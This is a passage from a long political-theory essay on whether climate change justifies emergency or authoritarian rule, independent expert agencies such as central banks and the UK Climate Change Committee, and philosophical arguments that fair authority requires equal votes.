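The comparison between the pandemic and climate change is weakest on timing. During the pandemic, governments could watch infections fall within weeks of a lockdown, and citizens could see for themselves when the worst was over. Even drastic emission cuts would take more than a decade to show in global temperatures. Anyone can check a country's emissions each year, but a ruler with emergency powers could insist throughout that time that the danger had not passed.

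Next, Mittiga has to show that climate change is a severe enough threat and that little time is left. He warns of failing water supplies, permanent drought in major farming regions and more armed conflict. He also writes that the world must cut emissions by 80 per cent by 2030 for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. The IPCC's 2018 summary, however, put the necessary cut in carbon dioxide at about 45 per cent from 2010 levels, which was still far faster than anything governments had achieved.

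The argument must still show that democracy gets in the way of climate policy. In 2018, voters in Washington State rejected a carbon charge, and the Yellow Vest protests broke out in France over fuel taxes. An essay on ZNetwork replies that the French protesters were objecting to a tax that fell hardest on workers. Their assembly called for action on the ecological crisis along with better wages and pensions. The essay blames climate failure on too little democracy, arguing that money and party machines filter what ordinary people want. This view has some merit, but Canada's experience suggests that making a carbon price fairer does not always save it.

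If all these steps hold, a government could do a great deal that would normally be unacceptable. Mittiga suggests that it might:

- restrict meat-eating, even against the wishes of a democratic public;
- censor climate denial and disinformation;
- nationalise or close energy and farming companies;
- bar people from office if they have a history of climate denial or significant ties to polluting industries;
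- set up institutions that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

Each measure would have to be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger required. Mittiga argues that Chile's government, for example, failed this test in 2019 when it responded to protests over a metro fare increase with soldiers and curfews. It could have negotiated, and its own police were a large part of the danger.

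The chance of success may be the hardest condition to meet. ZNetwork argues that climate policy affects how people travel, what they eat and much else, so it cannot work without their willing cooperation. This argument is more persuasive for diets than for power stations, which a government can replace without asking anyone to live differently.

Mittiga calls the argument a warning, not an endorsement of authoritarian rule. He says people who dislike its conclusion should act early, while ordinary politics can still prevent the emergency. In his view, good climate policy alone would not make a fully authoritarian government such as China's legitimate, though he allows that this might change if preventing collapse required abandoning liberal democracy. He also argues that even a democratic government loses its legitimacy if it does too little about the climate. Few governments are legitimate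 by that standard, so it is a poor guide to who should replace them.

### Is climate change an emergency?

Nomi Lazar, a scholar of emergency powers, and Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist, replied in "Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation" (*Journal of Democracy*, January 2025) that a crisis differs from an emergency in kind, not just in seriousness. Anyone can call a grave threat a crisis to make people act. An emergency is a legal condition that the proper authority declares, and it gives the government powers it does not normally have. They compare a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract.

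Emergency powers exist for dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary, such as a wildfire that will reach a town before a legislature can meet. Climate change is urgent, but it has been building for decades and will continue for many more, so Lazar and Wallace say there is time to make laws. People who still want emergency powers must believe that democracies can act but will not, a position Lazar and Wallace call "a refusal of democracy".

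They also deny that emergency powers in a constitutional democracy amount to authoritarian rule. Legislatures normally have to consent and courts can review what the government does, so a government may act first but must answer for it afterwards. This weakens the comparison with COVID-19, because many of the governments that imposed restrictions were elected and acted under existing laws. A single country would also struggle to show that it needed such powers, since it could not stop global warming unless other large emitters acted too.

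Mittiga (2025) responded in the same issue of the journal with *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*. He agrees that emergency powers must be strictly necessary, and notes that his own conditions drew on Lazar's earlier work. But he rejects the idea that an emergency has to be sudden and temporary. Suppose scientists discover an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century. Countries can prevent the worst only if they begin a huge joint effort now and keep it up for decades. Mittiga thinks this would be an emergency that could justify special powers.

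The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that only sudden dangers count, but a less convincing answer to the point about time, because a parliament with decades of warning can vote for the money to deflect an asteroid. The government would need special powers only if parliament kept refusing until it was nearly too late. Lazar and Wallace would then disagree with Mittiga, and a better definition of "emergency" wouldn't settle the disagreement. Lazar and Wallace would have to say that a majority may take the risk, even for those who voted against it and for children who could not vote. Mittiga would have to say that a government loses its right to rule if it obeys the majority.

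A smaller dispute is whether official declarations make climate change an emergency. By late 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions, including 18 national governments and the European Union, had declared climate emergencies. Mittiga asks why these declarations do not count if an emergency is whatever the proper authority declares to be one. Lazar and Wallace regard most of them as symbolic, and worry that people who hear constant talk of emergency will ignore the next evacuation order. Lazar and Wallace are more convincing on this point, since Mittiga himself observed in 2021 that serious action had rarely followed such declarations.

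The political theorist Lisa Ellis disagrees with parts of both positions. According to Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis*, she thinks Lazar and Wallace understate both how ordinary climate change is as a political problem and how radically democracies need to change from within.

### Who ends up in charge, and who can object?

People who want an authoritarian ruler to address climate change usually imagine one who shares their aims. Lazar and Wallace reply that even climate activists disagree about what is needed, and that some eco-fascists and green anarchists would welcome mass death or the collapse of the world order. A well-chosen ruler could also lose power to someone worse. Elections make struggles over power less dangerous, because the losers can try again in a few years.

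Lazar and Wallace compare the routine use of emergency powers to leaving a loaded gun on the table, where anyone with a cause may pick it up. They illustrate the danger with Germany's Weimar Republic, whose leaders repeatedly relied on presidential emergency powers when parliament could not agree. Germans became used to government by decree. After the Reichstag burned on 27 February 1933, President Hindenburg, at the Nazis' urging, signed a decree suspending basic rights, which opened the way to Hitler's dictatorship.

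The three conditions in the 2021 article are meant to prevent abuse, but someone has to enforce them against a government that may already have weakened the courts and parliament. In the published answer, Mittiga proposes giving citizens' assemblies legal authority over climate policy, which he expects will take disruptive protest to achieve. The result might be both more democratic and more authoritarian than present Western governments, because ordinary people would make rules that owners of polluting businesses found oppressive. The proposal partly meets the objection, since no single ruler would hold power, but it is far from authoritarian government as most people understand it. Mittiga also does not explain who would stop an assembly from exceeding its task.

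Another objection, as Lazar and Wallace point out, is that rulers who silence critics to protect themselves also stop hearing that their policies are failing. In China, for example, some officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose. In *Authoritarianism inferior to democracy in fighting climate change*, the political theorist Jan-Werner Mueller (2023) imagines climate scientists who campaign against a dictator's policies because the policies are too weak. The dictator restricts academic freedom to restore calm, and so loses the people best able to improve the policies.

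The suggestion that governments might censor climate disinformation has a serious problem. An official would have to decide what counted as disinformation, and might be tempted to censor a scientist who said the government's favourite technology did not work. Mittiga's answer does not deal with this.

It concentrates instead on whether democracies perform better than authoritarian states, and argues that there is no strong evidence in favour of either. Mittiga denies ever having claimed that authoritarian states succeed where democracies fail. That denial is too sweeping, because although the earlier article left the general question open, Mittiga wrote there that various authoritarian regimes "have been successful in implementing stringent climate policies", and contrasted them with rich democracies.

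Mittiga's complaint that Lazar and Wallace misread him is fairer on other points. He rejects the suggestion that his argument would support anything like China's one-child policy, and says he does not want rule by experts or a ban on climate sceptics holding office. His 2021 article did include such a ban among the measures an emergency might justify, but Lazar and Wallace wrongly treat saying that a measure might become permissible as recommending it.

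### Bostrom and inventions that anyone could misuse

In climate politics, supporters of emergency power fear that the majority will refuse to act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a danger that could come from a handful of people, whatever the majority wants. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

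Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist who discovered this would want to keep it secret, but could hardly persuade colleagues to stop their research without explaining why, and someone else would soon make the same discovery. Governments might then ban glass, search homes and monitor everyone continuously, but many cities would probably still be destroyed.

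Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which the world is in now, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing forbidden acts, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

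If one person in ten million would use an easily made weapon of mass destruction, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight. This is why Bostrom thinks a general defence against such weapons would require real-time worldwide surveillance, in some cases set up before the weapon was invented. Other inventions that could destroy civilization, such as a weapon that rewards whichever country strikes first, would require global governance strong enough to restrain states. An AI model that anyone could download would pose the first kind of danger if it could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus.

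A country would not have to abolish elections to stop someone from destroying a city, because almost everyone would want the police to do so. But if explaining a ban would reveal how to make the weapon, the reasons would have to stay secret, and voters could not judge whether the ban was justified. It would also matter more who was in charge, because a system able to find every bomb-maker could also find every dissident, and people who came into conflict with a world government would have no other country to flee to.

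Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that other considerations would have to be weighed before it could support any definite policy, including global surveillance. More limited measures could reduce particular risks in the meantime. For instance, governments could require background checks in some biological laboratories, allow only a few closely monitored companies to own DNA synthesis machines, and have customers order DNA from those companies. An elected legislature can pass rules like these in the ordinary way, but it would need specialists to enforce them and keep them up to date.

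## The case for independent expert bodies within a democracy

An elected legislature can give a long-run task to an independent agency and still keep the right to change the law. Supporters expect this to produce steadier policy than elections alone, with far less danger than emergency rule. They argue mainly that even a government that understands climate change perfectly may be unable to convince anyone that its policy will last.

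### Why investors doubt a carbon price

Suppose a company is considering building a clean steel plant for 100 million pounds. If the government keeps its promised carbon price, dirty steel will be expensive and the plant will return 130 million. If the government drops the price, the plant will return only 60 million. When the chance of keeping the price is *p*, the expected return in millions is 130*p* + 60(1 − *p*). This exceeds 100 only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent, so the company will invest only if it thinks the government is at least that likely to keep the price.

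The government has a reason to promise that it will keep the carbon price, because the promise gets the plant built, but it later has a reason to break it. Once the plant is standing, the company can't take its money back, and it will run the plant as long as sales cover the running costs. The government can then scrap the carbon price, please drivers, and still have its clean steel. The company foresees this and doesn't build the plant. Economists call this the commitment problem, or time inconsistency. It can arise even when ministers sincerely intend to keep the price, because they may change their minds after the plant is built.

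Elections add to the doubt. If the plant needs the carbon price to survive five elections, and each carries a 10 per cent risk of a government that scraps it, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which is just enough for the company to invest. If the risk is 12 per cent each time, the chance falls to 53 per cent and the company doesn't invest. Canada's household carbon price survived two federal elections, but the government dropped it four weeks before the third.

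Doubt also makes climate policy more expensive. If investors see a 50 per cent chance that the government will keep its promise, the plant's expected return is 95 million. To persuade them to invest, the government must promise a carbon price high enough to raise the return from 130 million to 140 million if the promise is kept, so households pay more than they would if investors trusted the original promise. The economists Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash made the general point in "Credible Carbon Policy" (2003) and suggested an independent agency as a remedy, an idea they borrowed from central banking.

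### What central banks were meant to solve

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the commitment problem in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and says it will not build dams there. People who expect it to relent build houses anyway, and once the houses are there, the government builds the dams.

They made the same argument about inflation, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later put it into a simple model. Suppose inflation of π per cent costs the country π²/2. Each point of inflation above what people expected is worth 4, because a surprise briefly raises output and employment. If everyone expects zero, the government does best by choosing 4 per cent, gaining 16 at a cost of 8. But workers and firms foresee this, so they expect 4 per cent and set wages to match. Inflation of 4 per cent then creates no jobs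 and still costs 8. Going back to zero would cost 16 in lost output, because inflation would be four points lower than people expected. If the government could have bound itself to zero at the start, it would have lost nothing.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed to solve this problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who dislikes inflation twice as much as the public does would choose 2 per cent, and the country's loss would fall from 8 to 2. But Rogoff also saw that after a shock such as a jump in oil prices, the same banker would do too little to protect jobs, so the banker should be stricter than the public but shouldn't care only about inflation.

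Early evidence for independent central banks looked strong. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 per cent, while Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Countries with independent banks had no worse growth or unemployment.

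Critics doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation can produce both low inflation and an independent bank to keep it low. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that an effect remained after they corrected for this.

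Recent experience suggests that central bank independence helps control inflation, although it doesn't prevent every mistake. Turkey's president dismissed several central bank governors while pressing for low interest rates, and official inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022. But inflation also passed 9 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in Britain that year, and both countries have independent central banks.

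Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegating to a central bank only moves the commitment problem. A government tempted to break its promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its promise to leave the bank alone. That is true, but the second promise is usually harder to break. A minister can let inflation rise by doing nothing, while taking back control of the bank generally requires a new law and a public argument.

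### How much else to delegate

In "Is Government Too Political?" (1997), Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked why independent bodies should decide only monetary policy. Monetary policy is technical, works slowly, and hurts before it helps, but the same is true of many other policies. Blinder suggested that Congress might settle the broad aims of the tax system, such as how much more the rich should pay, and let an independent body work out the tax code. Climate policy is also technical, slow to work, and painful before it helps.

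Garett Jones goes further in *10% Less Democracy* (2020), arguing that rich democracies would be better governed with slightly longer terms and slightly more appointed officials. Some of the evidence comes from a study of trade votes in the US Congress by Paola Conconi, Giovanni Facchini and Maurizio Zanardi. Senators serve six-year terms, and those in the last two years of a term were less willing to support freer trade than those with longer left to serve. This was not true of senators who were retiring or held safe seats. The study is good evidence that an approaching election changes how senators vote. It is evidence of harm only if their earlier votes were better, and a voter whose factory had closed might disagree that they were.

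Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is more cautious. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker argues that the need for expertise does not by itself justify independence, because experts can simply advise ministers. An agency should get real insulation only if it passes several tests:

- The legislature can state a clear objective and monitor whether the agency meets it.
- The public's preferences about that objective are reasonably settled.
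- Elected politicians would struggle to keep their own promises on the matter.
- The agency's tools are known to work, and there are enough outside experts to criticise its decisions.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

Interest rates pass these tests fairly well, although raising them hurts borrowers and helps savers. A carbon price has a severe commitment problem, and a legislature can state the price's objective in tonnes of emissions. But voters disagree about how fast to cut emissions, and an extra charge on petrol costs a rural commuter much more than a city resident with a good bus service. An agency with the power to set the price for everyone would therefore fail at least two of the tests. An agency that estimates future emissions and checks whether a government's plans add up would pass much more easily.

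### How the UK Climate Change Act works

In 2006 David Cameron, then leader of the opposition Conservatives, called for an independent commission with power to adjust Britain's climate targets, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). The Labour government refused to hand over that power. The Climate Change Act 2008 instead created a weaker body, the Climate Change Committee, which advises on targets and leaves elected politicians to decide.

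The Act originally required an 80 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019. To get there, the government must set carbon budgets, which are legal limits on total emissions over five years, about 12 years ahead. The committee recommends a level. Ministers then propose one, taking account of the science, the available technology, the economy and the effect on people who struggle to heat their homes, and Parliament votes on it. The government must then publish policies capable of meeting the budget. The committee reports on progress every year, and ministers must reply but need not follow its recommendations.

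The latest carbon budget, the seventh, shows how much influence advice can have. In February 2025 the committee recommended a cut of 87 per cent from 1990 levels. The climate minister, Katie White, proposed the same figure to the Commons in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change*. The Commons approved it, CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports, limiting emissions to 535 million tonnes over 2038 to 2042, or an average of 107 million tonnes a year.

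Parliament approved the total before it saw the policies for reaching it. Westminster Brief's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* reports that a minister told the House of Lords the debate was only about the level, and that a delivery plan would follow. Setting the total first makes agreement easier, because nobody has to say yet whose boiler or car must change. It also postpones the choices that politicians most like to avoid, which are the ones Tucker would least want to leave to experts. CIBSE Journal reports that the government had recently decided to cut the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence.

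Judges have made it harder for the government to set a target without planning how to meet it. The High Court ruled in July 2022 that the government's plan for the sixth budget was unlawful because it lacked detail on how the cuts would happen, and it rejected the revised plan in May 2024. Neither ruling told ministers which policies to adopt. The government published a third plan in October 2025. In a statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2026), ministers say its policies will also deliver most of the cuts needed for the seventh budget.

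Researchers have mostly studied the committee's influence through interviews and parliamentary records. For "The Impact of Strategic Climate Legislation" (2021), Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan interviewed people who had worked with the Act in government, business and campaigning. The interviewees credited the Act with better-informed debate and steadier policy, especially on electricity, but saw gaps in how the targets were carried out. In a companion study of parliamentary debates, the same researchers found that politicians from different parties used the committee's analysis as a trusted source.

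The 2014 review of Britain's fourth carbon budget illustrates how an expert committee can hold a government to its word. The chancellor, George Osborne, had obtained the review because he thought the budget might be too strict. The Climate Change Act lets ministers loosen a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must first ask the committee for advice. The committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify loosening the budget, and the government kept it. Ministers might have kept it anyway, and nobody can observe what Britain would have done without the Act. Ministers have also ignored awkward advice from the committee, for instance on diets and airport expansion.

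### What the repeal pledges show

The Act passed in 2008 with 465 votes in favour, 131 of them Conservative. Only five Conservatives voted against it. In June 2026 the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). No Conservative or Reform UK MP voted for it. Reform UK, a hard-right party that campaigns against net zero, has become "a major force in UK politics", according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026).

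The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act. Murray reports in *'A reckless decision': Conservatives pledge to repeal Climate Change Act* that the party said this would put growth and cheap energy first. The committee had estimated the net cost of reaching net zero at 116 billion pounds over 25 years, or about 70 pounds per person per year. An independent estimate can inform the argument, but it can't make a party accept the goal. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative energy spokesman, had written proudly that Britain was first to adopt legally binding long-term targets. Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) records that when a Labour MP read this out in November 2025, Bowie confirmed wanting to scrap the Act.

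The Act was still in force in late 2026. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion for its repeal that Bowie put forward in the Commons in September, and UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) records a private member's bill for the same purpose. Such bills rarely become law without government support, and Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, had voted for the carbon budget in June. The Act will be at greater risk if a party that wants repeal wins a general election, because a British parliament cannot bind its successors and an ordinary majority could repeal it. At least two general elections must take place before the seventh budget begins.

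Matthew Lockwood warned of this in "The Political Sustainability of Climate Policy" (2013), arguing that laws last when they create groups with a strong interest in defending them, and that legal targets alone may not create such groups. Still, the Act has done better than a bare promise. Conservative prime ministers kept it for 14 years, and one of them tightened it. It probably helped prolong an agreement between the parties, but it could not replace that agreement when it broke down. In the June debate, one MP observed that earlier emissions cuts came from simpler changes, such as moving away from coal, while the next ones will affect how people heat their homes and travel (Hansard, 2026). The consensus may have lasted as long as it did because few voters had to change anything.

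Investors can get a firmer promise from a contract. Since 2014 the British government has offered wind and solar developers contracts that guarantee them a price for their electricity for many years. If a contract guaranteed the steel company a return of 105 million even if the carbon price disappeared, the company would build the plant without having to guess who will win the next five elections. Repealing the Climate Change Act would not cancel such a contract. But the contract would also still bind consumers or taxpayers, even if the technology disappointed and voters would rather spend the money on something else.

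### Judges and Germany's carbon budget

Courts that enforce a constitution can be better protected than an advisory committee, because a constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law. Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but said little about what would follow. A group of mostly young people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this violated their rights.

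The court ruled partly in their favour in March 2021. The constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, and the court read this as a duty to stop warming by eventually reaching climate neutrality. It also considered an estimate by an official group of environmental advisers that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The law would have allowed the country to emit most of this by 2030. The cuts needed after that would have been so sharp that they might have restricted almost every freedom, including how people travel and heat their homes. The court therefore held that lawmakers had to spread the burden more fairly over time and plan beyond 2030.

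By this reasoning, delay affected the young claimants' present rights, because they would live through the sudden cuts. The judges did not have to choose a carbon tax or close a power station, and they refused to find the 2030 target itself too weak. Within months, parliament raised that target to 65 per cent, added an 88 per cent target for 2040, and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

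The episode supports the view that an insulated body can make politicians face a problem they had postponed. But the politicians could have resisted more, and they chose some of what followed themselves, since the court had not ordered the new percentages. In 2024 parliament also loosened the law, replacing binding annual targets for each sector with a check on total emissions over several years.

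Some of the expertise in the case was less neutral than it appears. The figure of 6.7 billion tonnes was based on the assumptions that the world should aim for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75 °C, and that Germany was entitled to a share of emissions proportional to its population. A stricter temperature limit, or a smaller share for a country that had already emitted so much, would have lowered the figure. The judges recognised that the estimate was uncertain but still used it as a guide to what lawmakers had to respect.

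### Goals and regulatory capture

Elected politicians can give experts a task and keep authority over its goals, as they do under British law for both interest rates and climate. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. This division works less well when goals conflict. A central bank told to control inflation still has to decide how quickly to do so, and a faster return to 2 per cent can put more people out of work.

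Insulated experts may also come to serve the industry they regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 25 million households 2 pounds a year and is worth 50 million pounds to one company. The company will hire lawyers to fight for the rule, but no household will hire one to save 2 pounds. Independence can make capture worse by shielding regulators from elected politicians, who have at least some reason to care about the 25 million households.

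Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it, because its officials often depend on them for information and may hope to work for them later. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed both Boeing's concealment and the regulator's weak oversight. An AI regulator that relied on developers to explain their own models would face a similar danger.

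Daniel Carpenter and David Moss caution in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture more often than they prove it. A regulator sometimes agrees with a company because the company is right. Politicians also depend on industry, especially for campaign money, so returning a decision to them may only change whom companies lobby. Publishing the evidence for each decision and restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving office can reduce industry influence, whether regulators or politicians decide.

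### Who can dismiss the experts

For most of the past century, American law limited the president's power to fire many regulators. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, served seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired two Democratic members in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

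On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will by the president was unconstitutional. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to provide this protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. In the court's view, the commission plainly exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, enforces them and sues in the government's name.

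The president can probably now fire members of dozens of bodies similar to the FTC without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose members have comparable protections, regulates electricity transmission between states and so affects how quickly clean power can grow. A company planning a power line must now consider what the next president will want from the commission as well as what the law requires.

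The court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day by five to four, it upheld protection for the central bank's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Trump had tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud. The court left her in office while the case continued because the administration had not given her a proper chance to answer (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and scheduled a White House hearing for 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Cook's lawyer replied that she had no legal obligation to attend (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). Protection from dismissal without cause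 is weaker if the person who wants the dismissal also runs the inquiry into whether there is a cause.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the FTC case, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. The commitment problem is not a good reason to exempt only those agencies, because investors in power stations need stable policy just as lenders do. The majority relied instead on history, citing the early national banks.

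Congress can still limit a president's influence. It could require an agency to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or demand votes from both parties for major decisions. It could also take back powers it gave to agencies on the understanding that they would be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto such a law, so its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses. Requiring more votes would make it harder for an agency to act, which is a serious drawback when the danger comes from acting too late.

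The majority's case against independence rests partly on democratic accountability. Roberts drew on James Madison's 1789 argument that officials should depend on the president, and the president "on the community". Voters then know whom to blame, whereas few could name a member of the FTC. But voters choose a president for many reasons, so they can hardly use that one vote to judge electricity regulation, and they cannot vote out a president who is already in a second term.

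## The case that fair authority requires an equal vote

Supporters of voter exams, emergency powers and independent agencies mostly defend their proposals by the results they expect, such as competent government, lasting policy or, for Mittiga, safety. Several philosophers argue that this defense is incomplete, because even if a panel of scientists would set a better carbon price than a parliament, someone must still explain why the scientists may make other people pay it. Some conclude that only a system of equal votes can adequately justify that authority.

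### Knowing best and being in charge

A doctor who knows exactly which operation you need still needs your consent to perform it. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, observes that the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from that consent, not from medical knowledge. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting one.

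Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer a right to rule from expertise, and he calls this the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he replies to Caplan, who had suggested extra votes for graduates: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best gave people the right to make and enforce laws, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. A powerful enough group of Catholics would only have to convince themselves that it was true to impose their rule. Estlund says that replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument.

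Estlund's own test is that a government must be able to justify its power in terms acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A qualified view can be mistaken, so an atheist may reject rule by the pope even if the pope does know God's will. But a racist who wants his own race to rule has no qualified objection to equality, and neither does someone who complains that the system fails to make him king. Estlund leaves the exact boundary open, which is awkward for climate policy because somebody has to decide whether rejecting climate science makes a view unqualified or merely mistaken.

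Estlund cannot justify democracy by fairness alone, because a coin toss would be just as fair as an election and much cheaper. Hardly anyone would accept that substitute, since people expect a vote to reflect some thought. Estlund therefore wants a procedure that does better than chance, and that can be seen to do so from every qualified point of view. His model is the jury. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because the jailer thinks the verdict was wrong, but nobody would owe the verdict any respect if jurors decided at random. He thinks democratic laws, including many mistaken ones, bind people in the same way.

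This makes his defence of democracy depend partly on how voters behave. He accepts that an electorate of mainly selfish, uninformed people would lack the quality that gives it authority. He adds that voters could do better even if they probably won't, but that possibility does little to give a government authority now.

### Biases that no test can find

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund argues that a country would not necessarily do better by giving extra votes to people who are already educated, because as a group they may also have traits that distort their judgement. He calls this the demographic objection. He grants that a better-educated population would tend to rule more wisely, other things being equal. But suppose schooling raises people's chance of judging a law correctly from 60 to 70 per cent, while a prejudice common among those who get schooling lowers it by 15 points. The graduates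 would then be right only 55 per cent of the time, even though schooling had helped each of them.

Cato Unbound's *Outsmarting Democracy?* (2006) gives a historical example. In the decades before 1949, American graduates were more likely to be white, male and Protestant than the rest of the country. They probably knew more about how to slow inflation. But racial justice was among the most urgent questions of the time, and it is far from obvious that an electorate weighted towards graduates would have handled it better.

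An epistocrat could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and sex. Estlund answers that someone could then object that the sample is unrepresentative by religion. Even if the state measured and adjusted for that too, the sample might still contain an unusual number of racists, which no realistic survey could establish, or share some harmful trait that nobody has thought to look for. The objector doesn't have to prove that such a trait exists. If a reasonable person could suspect it, the epistocrats can't justify their extra power to that person.

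The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, replies that Caplan's research adjusts for income, race, gender, ideology and other sources of bias and still finds large gaps between experts and the public. That is good evidence that those traits don't explain the whole disagreement, but it can't rule out an unmeasured trait. An objection that no evidence could answer is unsatisfying, though, because people could raise it against any group with special powers, including judges. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens rely less on guesswork, arguing that choosing voters for their observed competence will often by itself produce a biased electorate.

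The demographic objection also gives only limited support to equal votes. Estlund uses it against anyone who claims extra votes for special insight, including rural voters and victims of injustice, but he says he is not defending equal voting as such. He accepts that legislators and judges have more power than other citizens. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and defend representative democracy as a kind of epistocracy, because elections can select unusually competent people. Unlike power gained through an exam, legislators' extra power comes from voters who have one vote each and can take it back. A similar argument applies to an independent agency, as long as an elected legislature can rewrite its task.

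### Why the results can't show that people are equals

Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, argues more directly for equal power. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he says that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally, but that people disagree about what this involves and their own experience biases them. A city resident may think a carbon price with equal rebates treats everybody alike, while a rural commuter may think it punishes people who have no bus service.

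Even if a committee settles the matter and finds the fairest answer, the commuter cannot see that it has treated her as an equal, because she disagrees about what equal treatment would be. But whatever she thinks of the price, she can see whether she had the same vote as the city resident. Christiano calls this public equality, and it is why his argument depends on how power is shared. Because people dispute which results are equal, a society has to show its respect for them in how it makes decisions. The argument would be stronger if equal votes reliably gave people equal influence, but research on policy and income suggests that they often don't, and equal influence is much harder to check than equal votes.

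The same principle limits what majorities may do. In Christiano's view, a democratic decision has no authority if it clearly violates basic liberal or democratic rights, for instance by barring one innocent citizen from an election or two. Democracy's authority also weakens if one group almost never gets its way. He considers democracy intrinsically but conditionally valuable, and compares it to pleasure. Most people think pleasure is good for its own sake, but see nothing good in a sadist's pleasure. Ordinary injustice does not cancel a law's authority, so citizens would normally have to obey a law that set the carbon price too low.

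In *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny (2023) objects to inferiority itself, arguing that much of political thought makes sense only if people have a claim that nobody should stand above or below them. A servant whose kind master gives only wise orders may live better than many free people but still has a master. If graduates had two votes each, they would likewise have more power over others than others had over them, even if they used it to pass an excellent climate law.

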